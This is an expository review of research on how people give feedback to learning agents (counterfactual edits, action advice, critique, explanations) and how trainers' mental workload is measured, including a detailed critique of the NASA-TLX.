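Most work on counterfactuals in artificial intelligence, including the applications Byrne (2019) discusses in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, concerns explanations that a program gives to a person. Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, instead had people give explanations to a program. Forty-four students and employees at a Canadian university, none recruited as pilots, decided how an aircraft should avoid bad weather. They could stay on course, divert to either of two places at the side, or fly over the storm, and had to weigh safety against fuel. A program learned to predict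 each person's decisions.

Participants first decided 130 ordinary cases. In 20 more cases, they chose the best and second-best options, then changed one feature of the situation so that the second-best became preferable. The edited case is close to a counterfactual state, in which changed circumstances make a rejected action the right one. For half the participants, the program learned from the 20 edited cases in place of the last 20 ordinary ones, while for the other half it learned only from ordinary cases. All participants then decided 20 new cases, and the researchers counted how often the program predicted their first choice.

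The counterfactuals did not help. Agreement was 58.9% in the group whose programs used them and 71.8% in the other. Since all 44 people had written counterfactuals, the researchers could also build both versions of the program for each person. Agreement was then 63.6% with counterfactuals and 67.5% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the gap between the groups may therefore come from differences between the people in them. Even if agreement had been equal, the counterfactuals would have added work without improving it, since each required a second choice and an edit on top of the ordinary decision.

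Ramon Alaman and colleagues then looked at the size of the edits. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the option a person had first chosen, A, and the edited option that the person now preferred, B:

d(A, B) = √[Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²].

Suppose two routes are equally safe, and the person picks A because its fuel score is 0.6 and B's is 0.8. If the person edits B's score to 0.5, its distance from A's score is 0.1, and the program learns that the preference flips somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. If the person edits it to 0.1, the distance is 0.5, and the flip could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. The smaller edit locates the person's decision boundary more precisely.

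The results fitted this reasoning. The larger a person's edits were on average, the less they improved the program (a correlation of −0.34). Among people who made minimal edits, the version with counterfactuals did better than the version without. In the group that received advice from a program trained on edited cases, people who had made larger edits rejected its recommendations more often. These are correlations, so the reason may instead be that people who made small edits understood the task better or decided more consistently.

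Most participants had trouble staying close to the boundary, even though they could change only one feature. Ramon Alaman and colleagues set this limit because of an earlier experiment by MacLean and colleagues, in which participants assessing sonar predictions could change many features and found it very difficult. They attribute the difficulty to the number of possible changes and to some of them involving things no one could control. A counterfactual action avoids the second problem because it changes only what the agent did.

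People may also be disinclined to make small edits. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney et al., 2024) compared how people and software edited images to explain a program's mistakes. People made meaningful changes that were larger than necessary and brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. Similarly, a trainer asked when a right turn would be good will probably place the door squarely to the robot's right rather than at a borderline position. The trainer would have to imagine several positions to find the borderline, so the most informative counterfactuals probably also take the most effort.

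### Bits and effort

Researchers sometimes compare kinds of feedback by how much information they carry, measured in bits. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) apply this measure to two existing training methods in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Approval or disapproval carries 1 bit, while recommending one of eight actions carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

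Both figures are maximums. A trainer who approves nine times out of ten sends only about 0.47 bits per judgement, because the agent could usually have guessed the answer. Now suppose the eight actions are equally likely to be right and the agent picks one at random. "Yes" identifies the right action and carries 3 bits, but the trainer says it only one time in eight. "No" leaves seven candidates and carries log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average is about 0.54 bits. A correction that names the right action carries the full 3 bits every time, over five times the average for a plain judgement.

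These numbers measure how much information the agent can receive. They depend on how many possibilities the agent has to consider, though the trainer may have only one in mind. A person who sees the door on the left knows that the robot should turn left, whether the robot has three actions or eight. But someone asked whether a chess move was good might think for ten minutes and then send at most one bit.

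The same mismatch occurs when a trainer marks a recording. A complete set of marks on two 50-step clips could carry up to 100 bits. If the trainer may mark only one unbroken stretch in one of the clips, there are 2,550 possible stretches, or about 11 bits. The trainer could enter that mark with a single drag of the mouse, but would have done most of the work while watching the clips.

There is one reason to expect effort to rise with bits. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman measured how quickly people respond to a signal when each possible signal has its own response. Reaction time grew with the number of options, roughly according to

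T = a + b log₂ n,

where a is a fixed time for perceiving and moving, and b is the extra time per bit. If b is 0.15 seconds, choosing among eight keys takes 0.3 seconds longer than choosing between two. But participants in such experiments know beforehand which response goes with which signal, so the formula describes picking a known answer and not working one out. Practice and natural pairings, such as a left-hand key for "left", also reduce b. The law therefore bears mainly on expressing the message. A third of a second hardly matters for a recorded clip, but it could matter a good deal when the agent acts twice a second.

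### People training a moving agent

Bignold and colleagues tested two kinds of message under similar time pressure. After an introduction that explained how to solve Mountain Car, twenty students with no machine learning experience trained an agent on it. At each step, they could press one of two keys within half a second or do nothing. Ten students used the keys to approve or disapprove of the car's last action, and the other ten used them to recommend accelerating left or right next.

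Bignold and colleagues compared the recommendations and judgements with the known best policy and found the recommendations almost twice as accurate. People making recommendations had only two directions to choose from, so a key press in either group carried at most one bit. The extra information that a larger choice of actions would bring therefore can't explain any difference between the groups.

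They suggest that late feedback is one reason. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same from one step to the next, so "left" is usually still good advice if it arrives a step late. A judgement applies to the car's last action, and an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so a late judgement is often applied to a different action. If the agent picks among three actions, one of them right, a judgement that was correct for one step is correct for the next only if both actions are right or both are wrong, which happens (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of the time, or 56%. The recommendations were least accurate around the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which is consistent with the trainers being late.

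Bignold and colleagues also point out that people who recommend actions may be following a rule. In Mountain Car, the rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so a trainer can recommend an action just by watching the car's motion. To approve or disapprove, the trainer also has to notice which action the agent chose and compare it with the rule. Approval or disapproval may therefore have needed one more operation here than a recommendation, even though it gives the agent less information. The list of operations suggests the reverse for a trainer who has to work out the better action from scratch.

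That result probably depends on how easy the rule was and on the trainers having heard the solution beforehand. The trainers also gave their recommendations before the action, so they didn't have to think back to an earlier mistake, as a counterfactual action requires. Bignold and colleagues did not measure mental effort, and it can't be inferred from accuracy alone, because a late key press may be wrong even if it was easy to choose.

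Their experiment tests one prediction on people training an agent, that late messages harm some kinds of feedback more than others. Koppol and colleagues tested another when they measured the workload of several kinds of feedback. The evidence here on imagining different situations comes from other activities. Rim and Summerville asked people to think about toothache and tiredness. Ramon Alaman and colleagues had people teach a program to predict those people's choices, and no agent was acting while they thought.

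## Do people add explanations willingly?

Karalus and Lindner acknowledged that counterfactuals might burden a trainer, but added that people tend to enrich their feedback "without much thinking". If so, the extra operations in a correction add little to the workload, because the trainer would have carried them out anyway.

The claim that people add explanations willingly can mean that they want to say more, are able to, find it easy, or keep it up for hours. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a trainer who gladly explains may still find it hard work, may not think of a reason that the agent can use, or may stop by the end of the week.

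### What people can say when asked

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, asked 13 students with no background in computer science to improve a program that sorted email. The 122 messages came from the mailbox of an Enron employee, who had sorted them into four folders. Two learning algorithms guessed a folder for each message, and the researchers printed the message with the guess and an explanation. The explanation was a rule, a list of keywords or a similar message from the same folder. Each student read 40 sorted examples and then worked through new messages in three 15-minute blocks, one for each type of explanation. The students thought aloud and could write on the printouts or lay them side by side.

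Many of the students' remarks were specific. One student wanted messages containing "changes" and "policy" to go into the company news folder, and another thought a message belonged there because the chairman had sent it. Of the 331 suggestions the researchers coded, 53% were about which words the program should use. The researchers judged that existing algorithms could incorporate 27% of the suggestions fairly directly, and that another 24% would be harder because they relied on common sense, such as knowing which words people use in business. The total of 331 is a little high because it includes complaints, such as a remark that some keywords were "incredibly arbitrary".

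Stumpf and colleagues concluded that people "had no difficulty providing generous amounts of feedback". The amount is good evidence that people with no training in machine learning can explain what a program got wrong, but much weaker evidence that they found explaining easy or would have done it unprompted. A facilitator told the students that the team wanted their help to make the predictions as good as possible, then handed them printed emails one at a time. The study had no condition in which students could only approve or disapprove, so their explanations can't be compared with simpler feedback. The printed emails also stayed in front of the students while they thought, whereas a learning agent may move on before its teacher has decided what to say.

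After each block, the students rated their workload by answering questions from the NASA-TLX about mental effort, time pressure, overall effort, performance and frustration. *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) describes the same experiment at greater length but doesn't report the scores, even in its appendices. It says only that the program's accuracy didn't predict the students' ratings. It also omits the students' ranking of the three types of explanation by how easy it was to give feedback on them, although it prints their rankings for understanding and preference. Even if reported, the workload scores would only have compared three ways for a program to explain itself to a person.

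One appendix lists the number of messages on which each student gave feedback in each block, which gives a rough idea of their pace. The counts ranged from none to ten and averaged about 4.7, or one message every 3.2 minutes. Reading and talking aloud must have taken up much of that time, so the average doesn't show how long the students spent thinking about their feedback. Still, it doesn't suggest that they gave explanations quickly and casually.

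In the 2009 article, Stumpf and colleagues also tested whether the suggestions made the program any better. They reduced the task to two folders and used only the suggestions about keywords. The baseline program learned from the students' corrected folders and ignored their reasons. A second version turned each reason into a constraint, such as a rule that a certain word had to count towards a certain folder. A third treated the words a student had picked as a classifier in its own right, and let it help to label further messages. For suggestions that students made in the keyword block, the average accuracies on new messages were:

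| How the program used the students' feedback | Messages sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Corrected folders only | 64% |
| Corrected folders, with reasons as constraints | 59% |
| Corrected folders, with reasons as a second classifier | 77% |

So the same remarks helped or harmed the program depending on the algorithm. The constraints caused trouble partly because students tended to name the most obvious words, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, which the program had already learned. The explanations people think of most easily may therefore be the least useful to the agent.

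### Whether people want to say more

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people how much they valued being able to give feedback. They ran two experiments and recruited 180 people online for each. Every participant reviewed 20 emails that a program had labelled as about hockey or baseball. A third of them could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words that should have decided it. Half the people in each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the program. The program's accuracy was 76.5% in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second.

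The only two labels were hockey and baseball, so correcting a label gave the same information as disapproving of it. The experiments therefore compare simple feedback with something closer to an explanation, which the Enron study did not do.

Nearly everyone wanted to be able to give feedback, rating its importance on a seven-point scale at 6.4 on average with the weaker program and 6.3 with the better one. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people who had only watched wanted to give feedback about as much as people who had named words. Some people who could only correct labels found this inadequate. One wrote that telling the program it was wrong was "unlikely to make it more accurate without knowing how it made its mistake".

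These answers support one of the four claims about willingness, the one about wanting. Smith-Renner and colleagues caution that the answers don't show how often people would give such feedback in practice. People may be glad to have the option and never use it.

The results on frustration are less favourable to explanations. With the weaker program, people who could give feedback of either kind expected less frustration than people who could not, but the researchers report no significant advantage for naming words over correcting labels. With the better program, neither kind of feedback made a significant difference to expected frustration. People were rating how frustrating it would be to use the program to sort a boss's email, not how frustrating it was to teach it.

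Neither experiment measured effort. The people who named words had no choice about doing so, and all participants had the prospect of a $2 bonus for thorough work. When the researchers applied the feedback afterwards, it did improve the programs:

| Program | Before feedback | After label corrections | After named words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Better | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

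Naming words gained 2.6 percentage points more than correcting labels with the weaker program, and 0.7 points more with the better one. It also required each person to come up with 60 words instead of judging 20 labels. The results show that people can give useful reasons, but not whether the extra gain was worth the extra work.

What trainers do unprompted is better evidence of what they want than a rating. In experiments by Thomaz and Breazeal, people trained a simulated kitchen robot by giving it rewards. A reward was meant to judge what the robot had just done, but some people also used it to steer what the robot did next. They wanted to give guidance and had no other way to do it. However, steering the robot towards the right bowl conveys much less than an explanation and probably takes little thought. A reward given as guidance can also mislead the agent, which may apply it to its last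 action.

### Frustration and effort

*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) compared advice with approval and disapproval as ways for people to train reinforcement learning agents. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice, half starting with one and half with the other. In the game Radiation World, the agent had to find an injured person in a small maze and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. One agent learned from critique. The trainer commented in any words on what the agent had just done, and software classified the comment as positive or negative. The other agent learned from advice, which consisted of the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

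After training each agent, people rated it from 0 to 10 on frustration, performance, intelligence, how clearly it used their input and how quickly it responded. They rated the advice agent better on all five. If the two agents had been equally frustrating, a difference in frustration ratings at least as large as the one observed would have occurred by chance in about one experiment in 200 (p = 0.0046). People also spent less time training the advice agent.

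Krening and Feigh found no significant difference in the number of inputs people gave the two agents (p = 0.26). They infer that both methods were "equally effortful", not that advice was easier to give. Even this inference is too strong, because a test with 24 people can easily miss a real difference, and equal numbers of inputs may take unequal effort. The researchers adapted their rating scale from a common workload scale, as Feigh and Krening (2018) explain in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of slides about the experiment, but none of the five ratings measured mental demand.

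The slides also quote participants on why they were frustrated. One person felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another didn't understand how the critique agent would use the input. A third wanted to help that agent by giving it "more complex advice". These comments show that at least some trainers want to say more than "good" or "bad".

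However, the agents also responded differently to what people told them. The advice agent immediately followed advice, kept going in that direction for a while, and followed the same advice again if it returned to the same place. Critique only influenced how the other agent chose among its actions. *Characteristics that Influence Perceived Intelligence in AI Design*, a conference paper on the two teaching methods, describes the agents as having the same underlying learning algorithm, but this is true only of the part that learned from the game's rewards. People may have been less frustrated with the advice agent because it obeyed them, not because they were giving advice rather than critique.

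A second experiment in the slides supports this explanation. Another 24 people trained four agents, all of which took the same four words of advice:

- one followed each instruction for a single step;
- one followed it for five steps;
- one decided by chance whether to follow it, over five steps;
- one waited two seconds and then followed it for five steps.

People found the second agent the least frustrating and the one with the delay the most frustrating. The delay may have required some extra thought, since trainers had to plan two seconds ahead. But choosing "left" takes the same effort whether the agent always obeys or only usually does. Frustration can therefore change a lot while the effort of choosing a message stays about the same. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise attributes the lower frustration of action advice to its immediate effect on the agent.

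Radiation World also made advice easy to work out. Nothing in the maze moved, trainers could see all of it, and they usually knew the correct route. (*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later looked at tasks that hide information from the trainer.) Trainers didn't have to say why a move was wrong or when it would have been right. The experiments support the view that people would rather direct an agent than judge it, but they don't show whether people would willingly add explanations.

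Bignold and colleagues used participation as a sign of willingness. Trainers in their Mountain Car study were free to give no feedback at any step, so each key press was voluntary. People who recommended the next action did so at more than twice as many steps as people who approved or disapproved of the last one (p = 0.037). Because a longer run offers more chances to give feedback, the researchers also compared the share of steps with feedback. This share was almost twice as high for people who recommended actions, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.11).

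Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1146, citing the small number of participants. That number is also the exact p-value of one of their comparisons, on how well people thought the agent followed them, which suggests that they chose the threshold after seeing the results. They ran six tests in total. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at their threshold would be

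1 − (1 − 0.1146)⁶ ≈ 0.52,

compared with 0.26 at the usual threshold. The difference in the number of steps passes the usual threshold, while the difference in the share of steps does not.

Even a reliable difference in participation would not show that recommending took less effort. The agent carried out a recommended action at once, whereas approval only added a point to its reward. A trainer who sees an immediate result has more reason to press the key again. Bignold and colleagues themselves write that judging an action takes people less effort than working out which action is right.

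In their questionnaire before training, people who were going to approve or disapprove rated their understanding of the task somewhat higher than people who were going to recommend actions (p = 0.054). The researchers had given both groups the same explanation, apart from how to give feedback, and they suggest that judging may have been easier to understand. After training, there was no significant difference. Most people in both groups were also content with how long they had spent. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people are willing to recommend actions, and stronger evidence that they can do so accurately once they have been told the solution. It doesn't establish which kind of feedback was easier to give.

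### How long people keep it up

Karalus's simulated trainer supplied marks for 700 comparisons, which would take a person almost six hours at thirty seconds each. The experiments with people were much shorter. The students in the Enron study worked for 45 minutes, and the sessions with hockey and baseball emails took about 23 minutes on average. In Feigh and Krening's experiment with four agents, people often trained each agent for about four minutes. Bignold and colleagues had each person train for a single episode and reported that people gave feedback at an average of 9.15 steps. People had half a second to respond at each step, so they gave only a few seconds of input.

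Willingness to explain can be expected to change over a longer period. In the 2009 article, Stumpf and colleagues cite the theory of attention investment, which holds that people weigh the effort of telling a program something against the likely benefit and the risk of wasting that effort. The benefit tends to shrink as the program improves. In the experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues, naming words raised the weaker program's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points but the better program's by only 1.4. A trainer whose agent starts out poor and becomes good may therefore gain less from each explanation over time.

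When the email program explained its predictions with rules, some of the Enron students got through fewer messages the more accurate those predictions were. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be harder to spot in a more accurate program, and that people may eventually decide that further guidance isn't worth the effort, but this is speculation based on a study of 13 people. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants, though, valued the chance to give feedback almost as highly when the program was already good.

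Simple feedback can wear people out too. Bignold and colleagues mention that people complained of boredom and frustration when they repeatedly had to tell a film recommender whether it was right or wrong. Trainers who stopped explaining after an hour might have stopped pressing "good" and "bad" even sooner. To find out, researchers would have to follow both kinds of feedback over the same number of hours, which none of these experiments did.

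### When the interface allows too little

People who favour richer feedback can reply that a restrictive interface also burdens the trainer. If it accepts only approval and disapproval, a trainer who already knows the right action has to watch the agent try wrong ones and object to each. Naming the action once could be less frustrating and less work overall.

The evidence on frustration fits this reply. The trainer who felt powerless in Radiation World could see the agent heading for the radioactive pit but had no way to warn it. With the weaker email program, people who saw the program's reasons were more frustrated than people who didn't, and people who couldn't give feedback were more frustrated than people who could. People who saw the faulty reasoning but couldn't respond to it were the most frustrated.

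But letting trainers say more is only one way to reduce their frustration. Much of the frustration with critique may have come from agents that responded slowly or unpredictably, which a designer could address by making the agent react visibly to a plain "no". Asking for more can also backfire. Among people who saw no explanation of the better email program's predictions, those who had to name words trusted the program less than those who gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why it is needed and how best to help.

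A designer could instead let trainers say "no" without explaining why, and add a correction when they want to. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that this might do little harm to the agent's learning, since their reward model did almost as well with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons as with reasons for all of them, though those reasons were synthetic. But people would probably choose to explain the mistakes that are easiest to put into words, and the agent may need help most with the others.

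## How can mental workload be measured?

The studies of willingness counted messages and asked people about frustration, but none reported how hard the trainers had to think. Researchers can't observe mental workload directly, so they infer it from people's ratings, their performance, or signals such as pupil size, all of which can change for other reasons.

### The NASA-TLX

The most widely used instrument is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, originally for aviation. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes how they collected ratings of ten workload-related factors across 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, and used the results to choose six scales.

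After a session, the trainer marks each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Mental demand covers thinking and perceiving, physical demand covers bodily activity, and temporal demand covers time pressure. Effort is how hard the trainer had to work to reach their level of performance, and frustration includes stress and annoyance. Performance is the trainer's view of how well they did. It runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so a trainer in a hurry can easily mark it backwards.

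In the original procedure, the trainer also weights the scales. Six scales make 15 pairs, and for each pair the trainer picks the scale that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight, w, is the number of times they picked it, from 0 to 5. If r is the rating on each scale, then

weighted score = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / 15.

The "raw" version leaves out the pairs and averages the ratings:

raw score = Σ rᵢ / 6.

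Suppose someone spends ten minutes correcting the grid robot by voice, then gives the ratings below. The last two columns show weights from two people, one who sees workload mainly as thinking and one who sees it mainly as frustration.

| Scale | Rating | Weight, if workload means thinking | Weight, if workload means frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 2 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
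| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 1 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| **Score** | **45 (raw)** | **62.7 (weighted)** | **42 (weighted)** |

People mean different things by workload, so Hart and Staveland introduced the weights to adapt the score to each person's meaning.

*Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) found a comparable gap in real answers. Seven people did a short visualization task and then completed the full questionnaire. Their ratings averaged 51.81 without the weights and 65.29 with them, mostly because they had given mental and temporal demand more weight. Ten others did the task but filled in only the six scales, and they averaged 50. Someone comparing 65 with 50 would conclude that one group had found the task much harder, but most of the difference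 came from the weighting.

Pahr and Di Bartolomeo mainly wanted to find out how much work the questionnaire itself causes, so they had everyone rate it with a second NASA-TLX. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the six scales alone, and median frustration was 70 instead of 40. These figures are rough, because only 20 people were spread over three versions. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo still favour the weights because they show what each person found demanding, and suggest putting all 15 pairs on one page to make comparing them less tedious.

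The evidence on whether the raw or weighted version works better is inconclusive. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that had compared them. The raw version was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive, and she concluded that "you can take your pick". NASA still describes the weighted average as the official score, while Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, recommend the raw one. They also examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found that only 14 reported using the raw version and two the weighted one, while the rest did not specify which they had used.

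Smaller choices can also shift the scores. Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated the same task as more demanding on a computer than on paper. According to *Design Matters* (2025), the look of the scales and the rounding of ratings may bias results, and Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* examines the effect of reversing a scale. The choice of scales matters too. A person who trains an agent by key press will rate physical demand near 0, which lowers the raw average however hard they were thinking. Mansikka and Virtanen's *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (2026) raises a similar concern that some of the scales may be less relevant for fighter pilots training in a simulator.

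### Whether the ratings can be combined

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) conclude that combining the six ratings into one score is meaningless with either formula, and recommend analysing each scale separately.

In measurement theory, a comparison is "meaningless" if changing the units in a way the scale permits can make it false. For example, "today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful because it is true in Celsius whenever it is true in Fahrenheit, but "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is meaningless because it can be true in one and false in the other.

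The same test raises a problem for the NASA-TLX. Suppose trainers rate interface A at 60 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and interface B at 40 and 46. The averages are 45 and 43, so A looks more demanding. But nothing establishes that a point of frustration adds as much workload as a point of mental demand. If it adds one and a half times as much, the frustration ratings become 45 and 69, the averages become 52.5 and 54.5, and B looks more demanding. Weights from the 15 pairwise comparisons don't solve this, because they record which source of workload mattered more to a person, not how many points of one equal a point of the other.

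Hart's survey came out 17 years earlier but contains a reply. She acknowledges that the six ratings often correlate and takes this as a sign that they all measure some aspect of "the same underlying entity". Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and also found the scales associated with one another. If one interface is rated higher than another on all six scales, its average is also higher, whatever the units. The order of A and B flipped only because one had higher mental demand and the other had higher frustration.

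Richer feedback might make a trainer less frustrated but also make them think harder. If frustration falls by 30 points and mental demand rises by 30, the raw score stays the same. Hart's reply is therefore weaker for comparisons of feedback than for many other uses of the questionnaire.

Bolton and colleagues' advice conflicts with that of Babaei and colleagues, who criticise researchers for using mental demand alone. Babaei and colleagues argue that mental demand describes the task, whereas workload is the task's effect on the person. Reporting all six ratings as well as the total would let readers apply either view, but testing six scales instead of one makes it more likely that a result will be significant by chance.

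A more radical defence is that the score need not correspond to anything in a person's head. De Winter describes this position, operationalism, in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*. On this view, the purpose of a concept such as workload is to make predictions, and a measure of it is good if it predicts well.

An experiment by Babaei and colleagues gives some evidence of how predictive the workload score is. They had 98 people type sentences with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters. The highlight moved every second for about half of the participants and every half second for the others. People with the faster highlight needed about twice as many steps per letter, but their average workload score was 48, compared with 52 for the slower version. The difference was not statistically significant. Across all participants,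 the correlation between the score and typing speed was only −0.23.

This may not reflect a flaw in the questionnaire, because the two versions may have differed less than the researchers intended. Each letter took about 5.6 seconds in the slower version (5.64 steps of one second) and about 5.9 seconds in the faster one (11.81 steps of half a second). People therefore typed at nearly the same speed in both, and may reasonably have found them about equally demanding.

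Each person also typed at only one speed, so nobody could rate the two versions against each other. Hart and Staveland found that people disagree widely about the score a task deserves but are quite consistent about which tasks are more demanding. A difference in workload is therefore harder for the questionnaire to detect when the scores come from different people, each with their own idea of what 50 means.

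The NASA-TLX did better in some other respects. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, notes that the original report gave no measure of reliability. Babaei and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that is higher when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. It was 0.74, above the usual threshold of 0.7. They also had each participant type once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one, and the ratings of the typing were almost the same (49.9 and 50.6).

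### What counts as a high score

Babaei and colleagues summarise two reviews of published scores. Grier collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.21 to 88.5. Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found an average score of 42. The imaginary trainer's raw score of 45 is therefore close to that average.

That is little help in judging whether 45 is acceptable. In two of Grier's samples, people who did nothing but wait had average scores of 12.0 and 14.8, so even the bottom of the scale is uncertain. Typical scores also vary between groups. In *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?*, Hertzum found an average of 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians in real-life settings. Hart thinks researchers are a long way from finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high for any task.

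Babaei and colleagues cite evidence from Estes that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so the same difference in points can reflect a larger difference in workload in one part of the scale than in another. Researchers therefore cannot treat a score of 80 as a third more workload than a score of 60.

### A single rating of effort

On Fred Paas's 1992 scale, the trainer gives a single rating of how much mental effort they invested, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Babaei and colleagues recommend it, along with some longer questionnaires, for studies based on cognitive load theory. The scale leaves out frustration and physical demand, so it suits comparisons of how much thinking different messages take.

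The rating takes a few seconds, so a trainer can give one after every block of feedback rather than rate the whole session from memory at the end. Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience replaces the one before, and people can rate only what they remember.

Repeated ratings also help with another ambiguity. Babaei and colleagues describe a distinction by Xie and Salvendy between average workload, which is how intense the work is, and accumulated workload, which is intensity added up over time:

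accumulated workload = average workload × time.

Suppose a trainer who only says "no" reports an effort of 3 throughout a 20-minute session, while a trainer who explains reports an effort of 6 but finishes in 8 minutes. Multiplying effort by minutes gives accumulated workloads of 60 and 48, so explaining takes more effort per minute but less in total. This calculation treats every point on the scale as an equal step, which is only roughly right. Xie and Salvendy argue that a single rating for the whole session mixes average, accumulated and peak workload in unknown proportions. A NASA-TLX total has the same problem, so it isn't enough to determine whether richer feedback raises or lowers the total effort of training.

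The effort a person invests may also differ from the effort a task needs. A trainer who tries to think of a counterfactual state, gives up and says "no" instead can truthfully report a 2. Without a record of the messages, researchers can't distinguish that rating from one given by a trainer who found the explanation easy.

### The secondary task

A researcher can measure workload without asking about it by giving the trainer a second task during training. For example, a tone sounds at unpredictable moments, and the trainer presses a pedal as soon as they hear it. The researcher measures the trainer's response time first with no other task, then during training. If the average is 350 milliseconds with no other task, 500 while the trainer says "no" and 620 while they give an explanation, the delays due to feedback are 150 and 270 milliseconds.

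The method assumes that people have limited attention and give the main task priority. If so, they respond to the tone with whatever attention is left, and a slower response means less spare capacity and a higher workload. Unlike a questionnaire, the method doesn't depend on the trainer's memory or on what they mean by "effort".

Mental capacity may not be a single resource. Wickens's multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, holds that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. If the theory is right, measuring responses to a tone may underestimate the work of studying a video, while a flashing light would compete with the video for the trainer's visual attention. The researcher's choice of signal would therefore affect which kind of feedback looks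 harder.

The secondary task can also make the trainer's feedback less accurate. In fast tasks such as Mountain Car, TAMER credits each key press to the actions just before it, so if a trainer responds to a tone before pressing "bad", the agent might learn from the wrong action. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note that, more generally, a secondary task can add to the workload it is supposed to measure.

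A slow main task causes the opposite error. Suppose a trainer thinks for 5 seconds about each explanation and then waits 15 seconds for the next clip. They respond to tones in 700 milliseconds while thinking and 350 while waiting. Three-quarters of the tones come during the wait, so the average is 0.25 × 700 + 0.75 × 350, or about 438 milliseconds. Another trainer gives simple feedback, such as "no", without pauses and always responds in 500 milliseconds. Explaining then appears easier than saying "no", although it takes more attention while it lasts. A researcher can spot this error only by recording what the trainer was doing at each tone.

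### Time, errors and consistency

The software that collects feedback can usually record how long each message takes, so this measure requires no extra work from the trainer. A longer time may mean that the trainer is thinking harder, but it may also mean that the trainer types slowly, the clip is long or the trainer is careful.

Counting errors requires a right answer, which Bignold and colleagues had for Mountain Car but many real tasks lack.

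Consistency is easier to check. The software can show the same pair of clips twice, some time apart, and record whether the trainer makes the same choice. The result needs some correction for luck. If a trainer has a settled preference for a share k of the pairs and picks at random for the rest, the expected rate of repeated choices is

k + (1 − k)/2.

A trainer who repeats 80% of their choices when shown the same pairs of clips again would have a settled preference for only 60% of the pairs, if they chose at random on the rest. A fall in the share of repeated choices over a session could be a sign of tiredness, as long as the clips in later pairs were no more alike than those in earlier pairs.

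Good performance doesn't show that the work was easy. Kuo and colleagues point out that a person may keep errors low by trying much harder. A trainer who gives flawless explanations for ten minutes may have been close to their limit throughout. Workload can also be high when a task demands very little activity. Hart gives the example of watching for rare events, which can get high workload ratings because it is so boring.

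### Signals from the body

Pupils widen when people think hard, and a camera can measure this while the trainer works, without questions or an extra task. But pupils also respond strongly to light, so a bright explosion in a game could cancel the effect of a difficult judgement. Heart rate responds to mental effort, but also to movement, stress and talking, which makes it hard to compare trainers who press keys with trainers who explain out loud.

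EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast enough to detect the brain's response to a single mistake by the agent. However, the signals are weak, and blinking or speaking can obscure them.

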